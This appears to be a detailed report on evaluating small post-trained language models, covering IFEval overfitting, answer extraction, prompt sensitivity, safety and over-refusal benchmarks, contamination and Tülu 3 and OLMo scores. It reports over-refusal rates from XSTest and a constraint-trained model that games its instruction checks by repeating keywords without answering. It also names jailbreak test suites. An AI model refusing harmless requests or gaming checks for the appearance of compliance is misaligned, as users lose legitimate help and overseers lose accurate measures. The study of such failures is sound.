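IFEval's 25 instruction types are public, and developers can easily generate training examples for them. A model may then learn to count bullet points and avoid commas without getting better at following instructions in general. The Tülu 3 team tested for this with IFEval-OOD ("out of distribution"), a set of prompts with 52 other constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji or starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The final 8B model scored 82.4% on IFEval and 24.3% on IFEval-OOD. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 26.1% on IFEval-OOD.

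IFBench continues this work with 58 constraints and 300 prompts. Pyatkin and colleagues attached the constraints to unreleased requests from real chatbot users, and people checked that each request and constraint made sense together. In 2025, leading models such as Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on it.

The drop alone does not prove overfitting, because the new constraints may be harder. IFBench's developers looked for challenging ones, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. *Tulu 3* provides better evidence with an experiment that removed one source of SFT data, synthetic examples written from the perspective of invented personas. The IFEval score fell from 72.8% to 53.6%, while the IFEval-OOD score hardly changed, going from 17.6% to 18.0%. The model had apparently learned IFEval's own kinds of instruction from the persona data, and little else about following constraints.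 A floor effect probably does not explain the flat score, because DPO later raised it to 23.9%.

Students in CSE 5525, whose SFT data come from the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 recipes, could raise their IFEval scores substantially by keeping the examples that resemble its prompts, without breaking the rule against training on test prompts. Searching the training file for phrases such as "at least", "bullet points" and "do not use commas" would give a rough idea of how many such examples it contains. Data volume also matters. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, models trained on selected subsets did better on knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full data set still gave the best IFEval results.

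Training on more varied constraints helps models follow new ones. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 training constraints that appear in neither IFEval nor IFBench, combined them with IFEval's 25, and rewarded the model when a program found that it had complied. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The Tülu 3 DPO model's IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%. Combining several constraints in each training prompt also helped. IFEval scores were lower when the numbers in the training constraints came from a different range than those in the test (for example, at most 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20), so part of the skill was specific to the range of numbers used in training.

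The same paper compares DPO with GRPO on the same prompts. For DPO, the preferred response satisfied every constraint and the rejected one broke at least one. Starting from the SFT model, DPO reached 76.9% on IFEval, which uses familiar constraints, and GRPO reached 85.8%, a clear advantage. On IFBench, which uses new constraints, the scores were 25.2% and 28.6%. GRPO's advantage there is much less certain because the gap is only about one standard error with 300 prompts.

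### Useless answers that pass

Constraint training also shows that IFEval measures little beyond compliance. A prompt from Pyatkin and colleagues asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and requires at least 972 words, several keywords and at least six highlighted sections. An overtrained model kept repeating the keywords in bold without attempting the problem.

The Qwen model in the last row of the table is the most extreme case. It scored higher on IFEval than the finished Tülu 3 model but won only 1.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons and scored 15.3% on GSM8K. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute its low scores on other tests to the lack of any other post-training. Constraint training cut the Tülu model's AlpacaEval score from 33.5% to 21.3%. When they added a bonus for responses that a general reward model rated highly, AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6%, but IFEval reached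 only 86.1% and IFBench 30%.

A student can catch this problem by reading a sample of passing responses or by asking a judge whether each one answers the request without its constraints, as Pyatkin and colleagues did with GPT-4.1. Some newer benchmarks try to measure content directly. *LIFT* (2026) describes AdvancedIF, which has 1,645 prompts and expert-written rubrics with 6 to 10 criteria on average. Most of these criteria need a judge, so the benchmark is less simple than IFEval.

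### Checking for lost knowledge and arithmetic

After preference training, MMLU and GSM8K are mainly used to check for the alignment tax. MMLU has about 14,000 questions and a standard error of roughly 0.4 points. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions and a standard error of 1.2 to 1.4 points over most of its score range. For Tülu 3 8B, DPO raised MMLU from 65.9% to 68.7% and GSM8K from 76.2% to 84.3%, so preference training need not reduce either ability, although the Tülu 3 data are much broader than the HH pairs in CS336.

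A floor effect can hide such a loss. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU because each question has four options. If the SFT model scores 26%, an unchanged score after DPO doesn't show whether the model lost knowledge. The same is true of an unchanged GSM8K score if the SFT model solves only 2% of the problems.

Even a clear drop may come from how the program reads the answers. Stanford's CS336 prompts the model to answer MMLU questions with the sentence "The correct answer is _", and the program takes the letter from that sentence. For GSM8K, it takes the last number in the response. In one GSM8K question, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total, which is 72. The responses below are invented.

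| End of the response | Extracted answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "She sold 48 + 24 = 72 clips." | 72 | Correct |
| "She sold 72 clips in 2 months." | 2 | Wrong |
| "She sold seventy-two clips." | None, or an earlier number | Wrong |
| "In May she sold 48 / 2 = 24" (cut off by the token limit) | 24 | Wrong |
| "She sold 72 clips. # Query: Tom has 5 apples" (did not stop) | 5 | Wrong |

The same arithmetic ability could produce all five responses. If DPO makes the model friendlier and it starts closing with a remark that contains a number, its GSM8K score will fall.

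### Extraction, stopping and templates

These effects can be larger than most training gains. *zip2zip++* (2026) scored Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K in two ways. The model scored 37% when the program required the benchmark's exact answer marker and 75% under a more flexible rule. The gap partly reflects instruction-following, because the model has to write the answer in the required form, but it isn't a difference in arithmetic. The same effect appears in models much larger than those used in courses. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Claude 3 Opus scored 80.2% on GSM8K with automatic extraction and 95.5% when people read the answers.

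Using the same rule to extract answers from both models does not guarantee a fair comparison. *vSkipper* (2026) compares a modified checkpoint with its base model on GSM8K. Taking the last number as the answer made the checkpoint look 5.5 points worse, because the checkpoint sometimes added a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer. Requiring the exact answer marker made it look 5.3 points better, because the base model broke the required format on about a fifth of the questions. To fix this, *vSkipper* uses the marker where the program can read it and the last number otherwise.

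Training can cause such a mismatch. *Tulu 3* reports that its models learned to write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting notation that the MATH benchmark often requires. They also used LaTeX on another test that didn't require it, which interfered with their reasoning and caused errors in the extraction program. Accepting three answer formats on MATH instead of one raised some scores by up to 10 points.

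A model can also lose points by failing to stop after its answer. The base-model prompt in CS336 marks each user request with the heading "# Query:", and the generation software stops when the model writes that heading again. After SFT, students use a different template with "### Instruction:" and "### Response:", so the model must instead produce an end-of-text token, which it learns to do only if the training examples include one. Without that token, a model can solve the problem and then start a new one. A 14-billion-parameter model in *zip2zip++* did this, and its GSM8K score rose from 49% to 70% when the extraction rule allowed for the extra text. On IFEval, a model that does not stop can break word limits or fail to end with a required phrase, and loose scoring will rarely help because it deletes at most the first and last lines.

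A token limit causes the opposite fault by ending responses too soon. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) tested question answering with a chat template and a limit of 15 tokens. Cut-off responses made up 54% of the errors when the prompt contained no documents and 69% when it contained 14. Many of these responses used up their tokens on an introductory phrase. Raising the limit to 100 tokens reduced but did not eliminate the problem. Preference training often lengthens responses, so a limit that suits the SFT model can cut off the DPO model and make it look less able.

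The usual advice is to test a tuned model with the chat template it was trained on. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that post-training puts all its conversations into this format and that a tuned model comes to depend on it. But in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), adding the chat template lowered accuracy on 200 mathematics questions for all six models tested, including Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. The prompt also contained a worked example, which may have supplied the format that a template would otherwise provide. When comparing SFT with DPO, using the same template for both matters more than finding the highest-scoring one. CS336 uses the same template for SFT, DPO and testing, but its comparison of the base model with the SFT model changes both the template and the weights.

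### How much the prompt can change

Small models are also sensitive to prompt details that carry no meaning. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the character that separates worked examples in an MMLU prompt. Across 30 characters, the gap between the best and worst score was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 23.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B Instruct. These are extremes, so two ordinary choices will usually differ by less. GPT-4o, for example, had a gap of 45.6 points but a standard deviation across characters of only 8.8. Naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen's score by 14.2 points.

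*Tulu 3* compares two prompts for a set of mathematics questions from DeepMind. One gives worked examples in a style designed for base models. The other describes the task, asks for reasoning and specifies the answer format.

| Model | Worked examples | Described task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 11.6 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 19.2 | 32.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 21.2 | 54.7 |
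| Llama 3.1 Tülu 2 8B, SFT | 21.7 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 2 8B, DPO | 18.6 | 14.5 |

A student would compare the last two rows. DPO appears to have lowered the model's score by 3.1 points when the prompt gave worked examples, and raised it by 0.9 when the prompt described the task. The smaller difference may be noise, but a student who had used only the prompt with worked examples would probably have reported an alignment tax.

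Hardware and software can also affect results. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters (*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, 2025). On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the accuracy of one 1.5B model varied by up to 8 points. The variation would be smaller on GSM8K, which has more problems, but running both checkpoints on the same machine with the same software is still sensible.

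### Separating format from ability

Stanford's CS336 has students save every response, count those that the program could not parse and read some of them. This count is much less informative for a rule that takes the last number than for a strict rule, because the last-number rule nearly always finds an answer. In *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026), a strict rule failed to find an answer in 227 to 266 GSM8K test responses per run, while the last-number rule failed in at most one. Some of the numbers it found were probably intermediate results. A student using a last-number rule should therefore also read a sample of the wrong answers and count the responses that reached the token limit or continued into a new question.

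Under a strict rule, the true score lies between the reported score and the reported score plus the percentage of unparsed responses. Suppose the SFT model gets 40% of GSM8K right with 2% unparsed, and the DPO model gets 36% right with 9% unparsed. If every unparsed response contained the correct answer, the scores would be 42% and 45%, and the apparent loss of 4 points would become a gain of 3. The DPO model has about 119 unparsed responses, few enough for the student to read them all and check whether the loss is real.

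## Safety benchmarks and the problem of incapable models

A model that solves a GSM8K problem but writes the answer in the wrong format loses points, whereas weakness can raise a model's score on a safety benchmark. A model that can't write a coherent answer can't give a dangerous one either, and many scoring rules count its response as safe. A small model may therefore score high because it has learned to refuse, or only because it fails at most requests.

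### SimpleSafetyTests

*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) contains 100 short English prompts that almost any assistant should refuse, with 20 in each of five areas: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal items; scams and fraud; and child abuse. Each prompt's purpose is undisguised. Three trained annotators labelled 3,000 responses from 15 models as safe or unsafe. All three agreed on 92% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.83.

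Without a system prompt (general instructions placed before the user's request), the share of unsafe responses ranged from 0% for Llama 2 13B to 69% for Dolly v2 12B. A short system prompt asking for careful and harmless answers cut the average from 25% to 16%. This affects comparisons in CS336, because the base model's prompt contains similar instructions but the template for the SFT and DPO models does not.

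Stanford replaces the annotators with Llama 3.3 70B, and students report the proportion of responses that it labels safe. Its agreement with people on this task is unknown, but Vidgen and colleagues tested five other automatic filters and found accuracies from 45% to 89%. The best was GPT-4 with a purpose-written prompt, which recognised 95% of unsafe responses and 88% of safe ones. Errors on safe responses matter most when a model is rarely unsafe. If 2% of its responses are truly unsafe, a filter with these error rates would flag

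0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.12 = 0.137, or about 14%

Overall accuracy can also make a useless filter look effective. Google's Perspective API caught only 18% of the unsafe responses but was still right 72% of the time, because most responses in the sample were safe.

### XSTest and over-refusal

A model can avoid every harmful answer by refusing everything. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests for over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. It has 250 harmless prompts of ten types, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, and 200 harmful counterparts that differ by only a few words. Three of the researchers sorted the responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, with two of them labelling each response. The two labels matched for 94% to 98% of responses, depending on the model.

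The table adds full and partial refusals together.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat, original system prompt | 59.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, no system prompt | 29.6% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, no system prompt | 1.6% | 36.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, safety system prompt | 18.8% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 99.5% |

The original Llama 2 refused twice as many harmless prompts as the version without a system prompt, and the safety prompt made Mistral refuse more of them too. Testing only on harmful prompts would miss this, because the two versions of Llama 2 look identical there and the safety prompt appears only to improve Mistral.

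Simple scripts are a poor substitute for the human labels. A search for openings such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" found refusals in 7.5% of Mistral's responses to harmful prompts without a system prompt, while human labelers found them in 36%. The search also wrongly counted a GPT-4 response as a refusal because the response began with condolences for a dead hamster. Using GPT-4 as a classifier came closer, at 27.5%, but missed most partial refusals.

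### The Tülu 3 safety suite

The production suite in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) averages scores on six safety benchmarks. Several use adversarial prompts, which disguise a request to get past a model's refusals. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's scores after each stage of training. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

| Benchmark | Prompts | SFT | DPO | Final |
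|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 321 harmful | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| XSTest | 200 harmful, 250 harmless | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725, direct and adversarial | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 400 adversarial | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 300 adversarial | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless, all adversarial | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
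| Average | | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

The WildGuard classifier labels each response as a refusal or not. It also labels whether the prompt is harmful and whether the response is harmful. Rao, Han and colleagues (*WildGuard*, 2024) trained it from Mistral 7B on about 87,000 examples. The separate refusal label is needed to detect over-refusal, because the response to the Python question is harmless whether the model answers or declines.

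To test WildGuard, three annotators labelled 1,725 pairs of prompts and responses. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.72 on whether the model had refused but only 0.50 on whether its response was harmful. F1 combines the share of real refusals that a classifier finds with the share of its refusal labels that are correct. WildGuard's F1 score for refusals was 88.6, compared with 92.4 for GPT-4 and 66.3 for a keyword search. On responses to XSTest prompts, WildGuard scored 92.8.

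These figures may not hold for very small models. The responses in WildGuard's training data came mainly from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Rao and colleagues warn that this set may not cover every kind of response. A classifier that must choose between refusal and compliance also has no correct label for a paragraph of repeated words.

A model can also get a high average by refusing everything. It would score 100% on the four benchmarks that count only refusals and 44% on XSTest. Its average would be between 82% and 89%, depending on how WildJailbreakTest weights its two groups of prompts. The finished Tülu 3 model scored 85.5%, which is within that range, so a student should report XSTest separately, with separate scores for its harmless and harmful prompts.

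### Conflicting labels for a failed answer

Scoring rules differ in how they treat an answer that neither refuses nor gives any real help. *SimpleSafetyTests* includes an example in which Flan-T5, a 3-billion-parameter model, answered a request for bomb-making instructions with one vague sentence about mixing chemicals. The annotators labelled the response as not unsafe because it would not help anyone, and they treated garbled, confused and irrelevant responses the same way.

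| Source | Rule that applies to a failed answer |
|---|---|
| *SimpleSafetyTests* | Not unsafe if it gives no meaningful help |
| *SORRY-Bench* | Refusal, unless substantial content fulfils the request |
| *XSTest* | Full compliance if it attempts an answer, however inaccurate or irrelevant |
| *SafeCoT* | Rejection if it conveys inability to answer |

The guidelines of *SORRY-Bench* (2024), another refusal benchmark, tell annotators to label nonsense as refusal. *SafeCoT* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, uses Llama 3 8B to classify answers and groups "unable to answer" with "refusing to answer". Under the *XSTest* rule, by contrast, a weak model that attempts everything looks unsafe on harmful prompts and perfect on harmless ones.

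The *SimpleSafetyTests* rule is reasonable for estimating the harm a model could do today, but less suitable for finding out what it learned in training. Benchmarks for toxic language have a similar weakness. *Evaluating the Impact of Alignment via DPO on Performance and Harmfulness*, a student project at the University of Bologna, applies DPO to Dolly v2 3B and includes the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark, which scores the toxicity of a model's sentence continuations. A model that writes incoherent text can score well on this benchmark without refusing anything.

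Small models don't always fail harmlessly, however. Flan-T5 gave unsafe responses to 37% of the SimpleSafetyTests prompts, more than several larger models.

### Four kinds of response

A student can avoid the confusion by sorting responses into four classes:

- **Refusal.** The model declines the request.
- **Harmful compliance.** The response would help someone do harm.
- **Failed or irrelevant answer.** The response is garbled, repeats the prompt, changes the subject, or attempts the task too badly to be useful.
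- **Harmless help.** The response is useful without enabling harm. For a harmless prompt this is an ordinary answer, and for a prompt about self-harm it could be directions to support.

The two invented models below each answered 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless prompts with similar wording.

| Response | Model A, harmful | Model A, harmless | Model B, harmful | Model B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
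| Refusal | 82 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Harmful compliance | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Failed or irrelevant | 3 | 12 | 80 | 78 |
| Harmless help | 5 | 82 | 2 | 15 |

Both models have a safe-response rate of 90% on the harmful prompts. Model A refuses 82% of harmful prompts and 6% of harmless ones, a difference of 76 points, so it distinguishes between them. Model B refuses 8% of harmful prompts and 7% of harmless ones, a difference of one point, so its few refusals barely depend on whether a prompt is harmful. A model that refused everything would have a difference of zero and a safe-response rate of 100%.

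Model B could also become less safe as it improves. It complied with half of the 20 harmful prompts on which it did not fail. If further training cut its failures from 80 to 20 and it still complied with half of the remaining prompts, it would comply with 40 harmful prompts and its safe rate would drop to 60%. A student who saw only the safe rate would conclude that training had damaged the model's safety, although its tendency to refuse requests it can handle had not changed. The same effect could appear between a base model and its SFT version.

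CS336 students read ten responses, all of which the judge called unsafe, but most of the failed answers are among those it called safe. Reading a random sample of the safe responses would reveal these failures and expose students to less disturbing text. Testing the model on harmless prompts with similar wording shows whether it can handle the subject at all.

### Evidence from small models

The clearest evidence of this confusion comes from tests in languages that models handle badly. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested models on harmful and harmless prompts about the same local situations in English and ten African languages. The language model Grok 3 generated the prompts in English, Google's translation service translated them, and annotators reviewed the results. GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge, scored each response for safety and language quality. The table gives the scores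 out of 100.

| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Language, English | Language, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0 | 36.0 | 65.8 | 16.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.2 | 46.3 | 67.4 | 24.2 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, adapted to African languages | 70.0 | 50.6 | 68.0 | 39.7 |

The judge's safety score covered how well a response handled the risk, so it fell when the responses became incoherent. Azime and colleagues call the problem "incidental non-assistance": the model gives no help with a harmful request because its response is broken or incomplete, not because it has recognised the harm. They warn that counting refusals without checking language quality may overestimate safety. Comparing one model across languages provides better evidence than comparing unrelated models, because the weights stay constant. However,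 safety training may have covered some languages more than others, so poor language skill may not explain the whole gap.

Two other studies separate failures from refusals on a smaller scale. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026), a model with 28 million parameters writes the opening of a response and a larger model continues it. On 80 prompts that an assistant should not answer, the small model explicitly refused 31. The researchers counted the other 49 separately instead of treating every harmless fragment as a refusal. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) scores relevance as well as harm. Of the 29 responses with the lowest relevance score, 19 were stock refusals and the rest echoed the prompt.

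Developers can also combine safety and quality in one comparison. *Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's model, gives both the share of safe responses and a win rate. A safe response beats an unsafe one, and when both are safe, the better-written one wins. An incoherent model would gain little from this win rate, but the share of safe responses is still necessary because two unsafe models can also have similar win rates against each other.

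### What SFT and preference data change

The effect of SFT on safety scores depends heavily on whether its data include refusals. When Lambert and colleagues removed the safety examples from the Tülu 3 SFT data, the 8B model's safety average fell from 93.1% to 74.7%, while most other scores barely changed. They also found that harmless prompts resembling harmful ones helped prevent over-refusal. The Tülu 3 suite may overstate the model's safety, because the SFT data include prompts from the same collection as WildGuardTest, and the developers held out no separate safety test during development.

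In *AfriGuard*, two small models gave fewer failed answers and more proper refusals and redirections after supervised fine-tuning on harmful prompts paired with refusals and harmless prompts paired with answers. Adding explicit safety labels to the training examples helped one model but hurt the other, AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, even in English. Azime and colleagues did not systematically repeat the training with different random seeds, so the difference between the two models may be partly due to chance.

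DPO lowered the Tülu 3 8B average by 5.9 points. More than half of the drop came from Do-Anything-Now, which fell by 18.6 points, nearly six standard errors. XSTest rose by 2.0 points, only about one standard error. The 70-billion-parameter version's scores changed in the same directions. DPO may have made the models more willing to answer in general, but the combined XSTest score is not enough to confirm this.

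Rao and colleagues report both rates for another open model, the DPO-trained Tülu 2 7B. It complied with 79.8% of 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts and refused none of 250 adversarial harmless ones. A version of Tülu 2 with additional safety training complied with 2.3% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the harmless ones. This version had therefore learned to distinguish the two kinds of prompt, at least within this collection, which also supplied the safety training data.

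Preference training alone does not make a model refuse harmful requests. Zephyr-α and Zephyr-β are 7-billion-parameter models trained from Mistral 7B with DPO. On SimpleSafetyTests, 9% of Zephyr-α's responses and 36% of Zephyr-β's were unsafe. A student whose preference pairs contain few refusals has little reason to expect DPO to raise the model's refusal rate.

### No failures in 100 prompts

A perfect score on SimpleSafetyTests still leaves room for a substantial failure rate. If a model fails on each prompt independently with probability p, its chance of no failures on n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

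p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a model passes all 100 prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of harmful answers is 3.0%. A model that gives a harmful answer to one request in 34 would still pass all 100 about 5% of the time. Each harm area has only 20 prompts, so for a perfect score in one area the same limit is nearly 14%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 prompts without a failure.

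The same calculation applies to over-refusal. A model that refuses none of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts could still have a true refusal rate of 1.2%. The calculation assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter and that the scorer makes no mistakes. The SimpleSafetyTests prompts are handwritten and unusually blunt, so the 3% limit applies only to requests like them.

Small test sets also make it hard to compare two checkpoints. If the SFT model fails on four prompts and the DPO model on none, all four changes favour DPO, but a result at least this one-sided would occur 12.5% of the time if each change were equally likely to favour either model. Even when all the changes go in the same direction, at least six are needed to bring this below 5%.

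### Beyond a single prompt

SimpleSafetyTests and XSTest use single English prompts. They don't test whether a model keeps refusing when a user rephrases a request, adds context or spreads it over several messages. Röttger and colleagues found that tiny changes to a prompt could turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse. The CS336 evaluation also generates one response per prompt with the most likely token at each step, so its score doesn't measure how often a harmful answer would appear under random sampling.

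The adversarial prompts in the Tülu 3 suite cover only a fixed collection of disguised requests. Single-turn refusal tests also don't measure what a model does with tools, whether it gives confident but dangerous medical advice when asked an ordinary question, or whether it responds well to someone in distress. *SimpleSafetyTests* doesn't count a response as unsafe for lacking a warning or support, so a model can score 100% on the self-harm prompts without ever directing the user to help.

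## What full suites show about open recipes at small scale

During DPO, Tülu 3 8B's safety average fell by 5.9 points while its AlpacaEval win rate nearly tripled. A student who ran only one of these tests would have misjudged the training. Developers of open recipes publish scores on a full production suite for the same model after SFT, preference training and a final stage of reinforcement learning, so their tables show which measures tend to rise together. These models had far more data and tuning than a class project, but one has only 1 billion parameters, and CSE 5525 uses its preference data.

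### Development and unseen evaluations

Lambert and colleagues divided the tests for their 2024 Tülu 3 recipe into two groups. They used twelve development evaluations, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following, chat and safety, to choose data and settings. Seven unseen evaluations cover the same skills except safety, and the team did not look at those scores while developing the models.

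Separating development benchmarks from held-out ones matters because selection alone can inflate a score. Each time developers keep the data mixture that scores best on a benchmark, they fit the recipe slightly to that benchmark, even if no test question enters the training data. A student who tries ten values of β and reports the best IFEval score does the same on a smaller scale. The student could reserve another benchmark for testing only the chosen model.

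OLMES, the evaluation software that CSE 5525 also uses, runs both groups. For each benchmark, it fixes the prompt, the number of worked examples, the use of a chat template, the sampling settings and the scoring rule. In the Tülu 3 settings, GSM8K has eight worked examples, presented as earlier turns of a conversation. MMLU has none, and its prompt includes an instruction to summarise the reasoning before answering. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, the model passes an exercise if at least one of ten sampled programs works, which gives a higher score than a single attempt would. OLMES also saves the result for each question, so a student can compare two checkpoints question by question.

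### Removing test questions from the training data

Public training sets often contain benchmark questions. Lambert and colleagues searched for them using 8-grams (runs of eight consecutive tokens). They counted a token in a test question as matched if it was part of an 8-gram that also occurred in a given training prompt. They counted the question as overlapping if more than half of its tokens matched the same prompt.

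Suppose a test question has 40 tokens, and a training prompt is identical except for one number in the middle. The 19 tokens before the number and the 20 after it all lie in shared 8-grams, so 39 of 40 tokens match and the rule catches the copy. The rule misses a paraphrase that never repeats eight tokens in a row. The team also tried comparing embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as numbers, but found it hard to tell paraphrases from questions on similar topics.

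The team considered a training set contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any evaluation. It discarded every set contaminated with an unseen evaluation. If a set overlapped with a development evaluation, the team discarded it when the model did about as well without it, and otherwise removed only the matching examples. Removing matching examples cut 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR, a set of math problems that overlapped with the MATH benchmark, and 3.5% of a coding set that overlapped with HumanEval.

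The same problem can arise in a class. UltraFeedback, the preference data in the 2025 edition of CS224R, originally included items from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The Tülu 3 team used a version without them. If a student trains on the original release and reports a gain on TruthfulQA, the gain may come from memorised questions. Cleaning the post-training data also can't remove the effect of test items in the pretraining data, but this should affect absolute scores more than the difference between SFT and DPO, because they share a base model.

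### Tülu 3 8B after each stage

| Skill | Benchmark | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| | PopQA | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| | TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard | 69.7 | 68.7 | 69.0 |
| | DROP | 61.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| Mathematics | MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| | GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Coding | HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
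| | HumanEval+ | 81.4 | 78.6 | 79.2 |
| Instruction following | IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Chat | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Safety | Average of six benchmarks | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

DPO raised the average of the 12 scores by 4.1 points, from 60.6 to 64.7. Without AlpacaEval, the average gain would be 2.6 points. Scores for mathematics, instruction following and TruthfulQA also rose by 8 points or more, while those for coding and BigBenchHard fell slightly. The drop on HumanEval is about four of its 164 problems. HumanEval+ applies stricter tests to the same problems, so it adds little independent evidence.

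The knowledge scores also diverged. TruthfulQA rose 9 points, while PopQA, which covers facts about obscure people and things, stayed the same. The TruthfulQA gain therefore probably does not mean that the model learned more facts. The model may only have become better at rejecting popular misconceptions when the correct answer was among the options.

For five skills, Lambert and colleagues also pair one development benchmark with one unseen benchmark. Each cell gives the scores after SFT, after DPO and at the end of training.

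| Development benchmark | Scores | Unseen benchmark | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.9, 68.7, 68.2 | GPQA | 31.9, 31.2, 35.7 |
| BigBenchHard | 67.9, 65.8, 66.0 | AGIEval English | 56.2, 61.8, 59.3 |
| MATH | 31.5, 42.0, 43.7 | DeepMind Mathematics | 32.3, 33.0, 35.4 |
| HumanEval | 86.2, 83.9, 83.9 | BigCodeBench, hard subset | 11.5, 9.5, 7.4 |
| IFEval | 72.8, 81.1, 82.4 | IFEval-OOD | 17.6, 23.9, 24.3 |

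On average, DPO added 3.4 points on the development benchmarks and 2.0 on the unseen ones. The gain was 10.5 points on MATH but only 0.7 on DeepMind Mathematics, partly because the models had learned to write LaTeX where it did not help. On the two reasoning benchmarks, scores fell by 2.1 points on BigBenchHard and rose by 5.6 on AGIEval. On BigCodeBench, the final model solved six fewer problems out of 148 than the SFT model did.

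The BigBenchHard scores here differ from those in the first table for the same models. The Tülu 3 paper likewise gives the SFT model 65.9 on MMLU in one place and 62.1 in another. Using the lower figure would make the gain from DPO appear to be 6.6 points instead of 2.8. Both scores in a comparison should therefore come from the same table, even within one paper.

### Recipes closer to course models

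The closest published counterpart to the CSE 5525 project is the model card for *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), though the course starts from a different base model, Llama 3.2 1B. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer Ai2 recipe that includes a 7B "Think" model, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. The table shows each model's scores before and after DPO.

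| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 12.4 → 33.5 | 72.8 → 81.1 | 76.2 → 84.3 | 31.5 → 42.0 | 65.9 → 68.7 | 93.1 → 87.2 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2.4 → 9.5 | 50.5 → 67.1 | 52.1 → 59.0 | 13.2 → 14.1 | 36.4 → 39.9 | 93.2 → 89.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 43.9 → 50.6 | 77.9 → 75.9 | Not in suite | 94.4 → 92.4 | 74.9 → 74.8 | 65.8 → 67.7 |

Scores can be compared safely only within a row. All three rows come from Ai2's own evaluation framework, but the Olmo 3 settings omit the worked examples, sample at a temperature of 0.6 and allow up to 32,768 tokens per response.

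The OLMo 2 1B results are encouraging for students. The SFT model scores near the minimum on AlpacaEval, with the equivalent of about 19 wins on 805 prompts, while the DPO model has about 76. If the outcomes are independent wins and losses, that difference is six standard errors. The IFEval gain is twice that of the 8B model. However, the MATH score hardly changes, so the GSM8K gain does not show a general improvement in mathematics.

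Reinforcement learning then raised OLMo 2 1B's scores to 68.3 on GSM8K, 20.7 on MATH and 70.1 on IFEval. This stage of the Tülu 3 recipe, which OLMo 2 follows, rewards these kinds of task. The model's AlpacaEval score fell to 9.1 and its safety score to 87.6. When a student compares a DPO model with the finished OLMo 2 1B Instruct, the latter has therefore had a further stage of training, which added 9 points on GSM8K.

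*OLMoE*, a related model, follows the same pattern. It has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. According to its model card, *OLMoE 1B 7B 0125 Instruct*, DPO raised AlpacaEval from 5.8 to 19.5 and GSM8K from 55.7 to 64.6, while MATH fell from 21.4 to 20.4 and MMLU from 55.3 to 54.9.
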